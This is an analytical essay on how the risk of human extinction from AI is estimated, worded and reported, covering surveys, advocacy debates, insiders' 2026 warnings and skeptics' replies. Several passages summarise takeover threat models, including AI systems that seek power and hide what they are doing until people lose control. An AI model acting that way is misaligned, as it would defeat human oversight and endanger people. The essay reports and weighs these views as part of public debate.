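The probability in the third row should not be higher than the one in the first, because any extinction that happens because people can't control AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves, but the group whose question named a cause gave a median twice as high. Perhaps they found a failure of control easier to picture than unspecified "advances". The doubling overstates the difference, because people favor round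 numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the mean rose by only about a fifth.

DailyAI reported that the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance also varied across the four questions, from 37.8% to 51.4%. A writer could accurately report either "more than a third" or "more than half", depending on which question they cited.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its lead researcher described those results as "coming soon" in the organization's *FAQ*. Other researchers still rely on the 2023 edition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, used it as the benchmark for expert opinion.

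Experts, too, can be concerned about extinction without it being their main worry. In another survey, reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their biggest worry. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). This doesn't contradict AI Impacts, though the article presents it as a corrective to extinction hype. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

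Definitions of catastrophe have an even larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 70%. The death toll is close to the one in California's SB 53 and far below extinction, so these forecasts don't show how likely extinction is.

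### How disempowerment became death

AI Impacts' question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, but the survey didn't ask researchers to divide their estimate between the two. A researcher who answered 5% could have thought nearly all of that risk was disempowerment. MacAskill, for example, thinks people would probably survive losing power to AI.

Disempowerment began to disappear from summaries as soon as the results came out. In a January 2024 social media post, reproduced by DailyAI, AI Impacts itself shortened the phrase to "human extinction or similar". Most readers would not guess that "similar" could include outcomes in which humanity survives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* observed that within days the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

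Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by giving a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the researchers' median answer to the question about control was 10%. Gizmodo combined the cause from that question with the number from another, and left out the possibility that some people would survive.

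## Should people who fear extinction say so?

Some journalists have described disempowerment as extinction, but many people who do fear extinction have used milder terms, mostly to keep the support of officials and colleagues. Since 2025 more of them have gone back to saying "extinction", and in September 2026 employees of Anthropic used the word before an audience of millions.

### The case for candor

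Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on extinction risk, has complained that "AI safety" became a euphemism for preventing human extinction. Insiders know this, but a minister who hears the phrase may think of driverless cars that brake too late. She could fund an AI safety institute without learning that half its staff joined because they fear extinction. Other people can also easily use the phrase for different concerns. When Kamala Harris defined it in 2023 to include biased algorithms, she was close to its ordinary meaning, and people who had used it as a code word for preventing extinction were partly to blame for the confusion.

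Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In a 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", he argued that how people talk about their fear of extinction affects how listeners judge it. Listeners treat the fear as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious problem that also worries Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Cautious advocates may therefore be losing the credibility they hope to protect. Soares relies mostly on anecdotes, and people who agree to talk to the president of MIRI are probably more receptive than most.

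MIRI follows his advice. Its paper *The Problem* calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments don't intervene, and the institute's research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. Many experts think this estimate is far too high, but it is stated clearly.

Supporters of candor also accuse AI companies of writing "catastrophic" to avoid writing "extinction". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, made a similar charge. In his resignation post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment referred to "catastrophic harm initiated by the AI", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits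 as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

That phrase proves little by itself, because catastrophic harm includes extinction under most definitions and a company should plan for smaller disasters too. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also signed a statement in 2023 that used the word "extinction". It would be more revealing if a company described the same danger differently to different audiences. On 29 September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The warning suggests that Anthropic will use the stronger word when it has a legal reason to. It doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks such an outcome is, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

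PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has tried to recruit people over harms other than extinction. One of its organizers expected those who joined for other reasons to come to care about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody joined as a result. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer isn't sure why, but now wants extinction to be at the center of everything PauseAI does. When the group protested that Google DeepMind had broken its promises from the Seoul summit, it cited extinction in its signs and speeches as a major reason to care.

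This is one organizer's experience, with no comparison to a campaign that led with extinction from the start. Artists who want to be paid for their work have no obvious reason to join a campaign for a worldwide pause. Even if some had joined, they might have left once the AI companies agreed to pay them.

### The case for other words

An advocate who opens with extinction asks her listeners to accept the most disputed claim first, even if the law she wants doesn't depend on it. If she needs 41 votes in an assembly, she can't rely only on legislators who share her fear of extinction. In a 2025 test by the Seismic Foundation, warnings about jobs persuaded more people than warnings about existential risk.

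Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more concerned about what happens when the public mood changes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that a backlash against warnings about AI was inevitable, as were polarization and gridlock. By 2025, politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities, although he thought the danger was getting closer. He wants people to discuss the risks in a "sober, fact-based" way that is "well equipped to survive changing tides", and to admit that they could be wrong.

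But sober wording can leave out the most important information. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is higher than most extinction estimates that caused a panic a year later, but a listener can't tell whether he meant a depression, a dictatorship or the death of everyone.

Alarm may also make people feel helpless. Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving AI models and urged researchers to demand different conditions, but most of his readers could do neither. The Indian Express's *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* predicted indifference instead, because people already live with nuclear weapons and heat waves and AI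 would have to "get in line". These are two journalists' impressions, and they conflict. Both suggest that a warning works better if it gives readers something to do.

The most serious fear is of violence. Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, but it got no further than the driveway gate. According to the blog post *On AI Doom*, the suspect had written that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction, and his beliefs weren't far from those of many leading figures in the field. Someone who is certain that a few executives are about to kill everyone could conclude that almost anything is justified to stop them.

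This is a good reason to avoid false certainty and to condemn violence every time the subject comes up, but a weaker reason not to mention extinction at all. Animal rights activists have burned down laboratories because they believed experiments on animals were torture, but few people concluded that peaceful critics should stop objecting. If a danger is real, people need to hear about it to deal with it lawfully.

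### Do nearer harms justify the same rules?

Advocates could avoid the question of whether to mention extinction if more ordinary dangers justified the same laws. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts want tighter oversight because of incidents that have already happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects most talk of AI doom but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

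Naming a nearer danger can also lead to better remedies. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what people could lose, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. If AI helped someone make a deadly virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, and better public health institutions would reduce humanity's vulnerability to it whether or not AI was involved. Benthall therefore finds it odd that warnings of extinction create alarm about AI but not about neglected research on epidemics. His formula works less well for a superintelligent system that is looking for weaknesses, because the system could try another route if one were closed.

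The nearer harms, such as fraud and lost jobs, are probably enough to justify audits, security rules and incident reports, but they are not enough to justify a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and it bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. A ban on superintelligence would have at least the first two, and it is hard to see how the nearer harms could justify it. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to make society more resilient, partly because countries can't control AI as they control enriched uranium.

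Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, has tried to connect the two kinds of argument. He fears that AI systems could take over, but in November he also argued on security grounds that companies should pause improvements to their training algorithms. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an adversary could steal the companies' methods and race ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). An official who dismisses the idea of a takeover could still accept this argument. But Christiano thinks the companies could fix their security within months, possibly six to twelve, and the argument would then no longer apply, even if the danger of a takeover had grown.

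### Where the dispute is about honesty

Much of this disagreement is about facts. People differ on how likely extinction is, how audiences react to hearing about it, and whether rules written for smaller disasters would also prevent the largest one. Surveys and experiments could settle how audiences react, but nobody seems to have tested the same campaign on legislators with and without the word "extinction".

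The dispute about honesty would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a lobbyist thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and asks a senator to support tests of whether AI models can help terrorists make a virus. She does worry about terrorists, so everything she says is true. She would be lying if the senator asked what worries her most and she answered "terrorists". But even if he never asks, he may believe the tests would deal with the main danger, and so vote against a stronger bill the next year.

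Her defenders could say that every lobbyist picks arguments to suit the listener, and that senators know this. That defence is fair as long as the argument she gives would justify the law by itself, but much less fair if she wants the law only as a first step towards a halt she hasn't mentioned.

People can be candid about AI risk without using the word "extinction". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and of an AI-enabled coup at 10% is being candid when she talks about coups first. William MacAskill thinks people would probably survive losing power to AI, so "disempowerment" describes his fear better. Critch's complaint applies only to people who choose a milder word than the one that fits what they believe.

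### How the word came back in 2025

In September 2025, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence. The title gives no date or probability and allows for no survivors. The book became a bestseller, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. A book with a blunt title can therefore sell well, though its buyers may not have agreed with the title.

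A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Only the preamble mentioned extinction, at the end of a list of concerns that began with people becoming economically obsolete and included the loss of civil liberties. According to *AI Safety Briefing*, an anonymous web page, the statement has more than 136,000 signatures.

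People who agreed that AI posed an extinction risk could sign the 2023 text even if they disagreed about policy. The 2025 text asked them to agree on a policy, and someone who feared only unemployment had as much reason to sign it as someone who feared death. It committed its signatories to far more than the 2023 text did, and no head of a leading AI company signed it.

### What four insiders wrote in September 2026

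Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger led an alignment team at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks led the company's work on overseeing AI systems, including ones more capable than their overseers. Christiano published a statement on 9 September, when he joined OpenAI's board. The table quotes their statements, along with two remarks Christiano made in November.

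| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI "could kill us all" | None | "By the end of the decade" |
| Hubinger, September | AI "could kill all humans" | More than 10% | "Within the next decade" |
| Marks, September | "Human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | None | "Could happen in the next few years" |
| Christiano, 9 September | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | 4%, then 15% | The next year, then the next three years |
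| Christiano, lecture in November | People can't live normally because they are "dead or enslaved" or suffer collateral damage | "Maybe 20 percent" | Within a year |
| Christiano, podcast in November | AI takeover | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | The next year |

Coxon described what "the people building AI" believe, and the word "could" covers any probability above zero. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but gave the 10% as his personal view. Marks, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. None of the three published a survey of their colleagues, so their posts are better evidence of their own beliefs than of the industry's.

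They were also referring to future systems. Hubinger wrote in a second post that the risk from present models was low, and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both qualifications spread less widely than the original posts.

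Marks's parenthesis amused Benthall, who asked what could be as bad as human extinction. Philosophers have been answering that question since Bostrom's 2002 paper, and their usual answer is a permanent worldwide tyranny. Marks was probably trying to be accurate, but the phrase puzzles readers who don't know this background.

Christiano chose different words because he was making a different claim. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. This wording allows for survivors and leaves open how likely the deaths are. If two-thirds of such losses of control ended in extinction, his 15% chance of losing control over three years would mean a 10% chance of extinction. If MacAskill is right that people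 would survive perhaps 80% of the time, the chance of extinction would be 3%.

Christiano mentioned the deaths in plain English later in the same statement, so "loss of control" was not a euphemism here. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported his statement with "extinction" in the headline, a word he had not used. The Los Angeles Times, in a summary of its news article about the warnings, changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which shortened the period from ten years to about four. If the risk were spread evenly over the years, the annual risk would be about two and a half times as high.

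### Did Christiano change his mind?

Christiano's estimates for the next year, which seem to rise from 4% to 10% or even 20% within about two months, don't all measure the same thing. The 20% comes from a lecture in Toronto and includes cases where collateral damage disrupts people's lives but no takeover succeeds. The 10% is a rough order of magnitude. In September, when his estimate was 4%, he could also have said that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10%. Still, he probably had become more worried. Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems had affected his view.

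At the lecture he also said that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes the whole sentence but opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds humanity gets over the next year or so. That opening leaves out the condition, so it presents a warning about the most reckless course as a forecast.

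Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano also told the lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim, taken literally, implies that they had at least about a one-in-four chance of dying because of AI at some point in their lives. This is compatible with his other estimates, which cover only one to three years, but few listeners would have worked it out.

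He had earlier put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki, and distinguished extinction from other ways humanity could lose its future. The 22% estimate had no three-year limit, so it can't be compared directly with the 15%.

Christiano warned against reading too much into such figures. He said he used his September numbers to convey his subjective beliefs and "roughly how big I think the problem is", and that they were not the output of a precise model.

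### What do the insiders know?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in September 2026 that such forecasts rest on no special knowledge. Someone who works at Anthropic may know what an unreleased model can do, but not how that model's successors would kill eight billion people. Narayanan had also criticized the 2023 extinction statement.

Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, called predictions of extinction "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times, because every one depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule out extinction by any of these routes, but found that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where the probabilities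 come from, and reports Marcus's point that most of the worried insiders know little about the fields where they imagine disaster happening. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Ball, objected to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. An AI engineer isn't automatically an expert on viruses, power grids or war.

People can usually defend a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example of the second method. When there were fears that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated in 1942 whether the reaction could sustain itself, and found that it could not. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no theory of AI comes close to the physics Bethe used.

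The same article argues that extinction "distorts the arithmetic", because almost any cost seems tolerable compared with it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that extinction is likely because it would be terrible. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks the probability is 10%, because even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then favor spending a great deal to prevent it.

One reply is that the insiders do know something about some of the steps in Christiano's argument. In that argument, AI systems take over AI research, their improvements speed up further research, and superintelligence follows. Companies train their systems to get as much reward as they can, which could lead those systems to seek power and hide what they are doing, and people then lose control. Employees of AI companies can judge better than outsiders how much research AI already does, and they may see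 misbehavior that never becomes public.

In November he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down, and about a 10% chance of a takeover. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he was implying that roughly 30% of the cases with superintelligence would end in one. Inside knowledge helps in estimating the chance of superintelligence, helps less with the chance of a takeover, and hardly helps with how many people would die. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against claims about extinction and weakest against claims that superintelligence is coming soon.

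A second reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either, and a government that does nothing is relying on the lower number. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer with their principle that people who want to restrict others' freedom must provide the stronger evidence. That rule is reasonable for most technologies, but it is more doubtful when the evidence might arrive too late to be useful, which is what people who fear extinction expect.

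Other replies concern the skeptics' view of AI itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes claims in an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that advanced AI would spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back progress, and that people could control AI without aligning its goals. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* tells Pinker, another skeptic, that he had found further progress implausible at each generation of AI since 2019. If skeptics have underestimated AI's progress before, they should be less confident about where it will stop. But correctly predicting how capable AI becomes doesn't guarantee a correct prediction about whether it kills anyone.

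A 2022 forecasting tournament also offers some evidence on whether expertise explains the high numbers. AI specialists gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 2%. The superforecasters had access to surveys of AI experts but were mostly unpersuaded. They may have been right to discount a profession's fears about its own work, or too slow to accept something unprecedented.

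Hubinger's 10% is best read as a sincere judgment by a well-informed person about something nobody knows how to measure. Axios observes that people inside an AI lab can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Explaining what kind of estimate it is, as Christiano did in a footnote, weakens the warning only a little and gives critics much less to object to.

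### Did official wording change afterwards?

The warnings quickly changed what politicians talked about, but had much less effect on the official texts they wrote. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". He had already written to the heads of AI companies about catastrophic risks in August, and had proposed a ban on superintelligence by the day after Coxon's post, so the post can't explain much of his wording. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose title mentions the technology but not the harm, would forbid developing superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times.

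Governor Newsom signed two more California bills in the week of the warnings, one on independent organizations that check AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. Legislators had written both before Coxon resigned. The White House accord at the end of September listed much the same threats as earlier texts. Anthropic's draft bill, which reporters described in October, kept SB 53's casualty threshold, although two of the company's researchers had just warned that everyone could die.

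Two or three months is a short time to rewrite a bill, and "extinction" is an awkward word for legislators anyway, because a law has to forbid or require something a company does, and no company plans to cause extinction. Politicians could still have used the word in a preamble, as the Future of Life Institute did, but none of these texts is known to have done so.

The warnings had a clearer effect on other insiders. In *AI #189* in October, Zvi described a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, and mentioned another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. The Center for AI Safety had hoped for something similar from its one-sentence statement in 2023. Zvi also reported that opponents were responding with personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety and still mainly targeting effective altruism.
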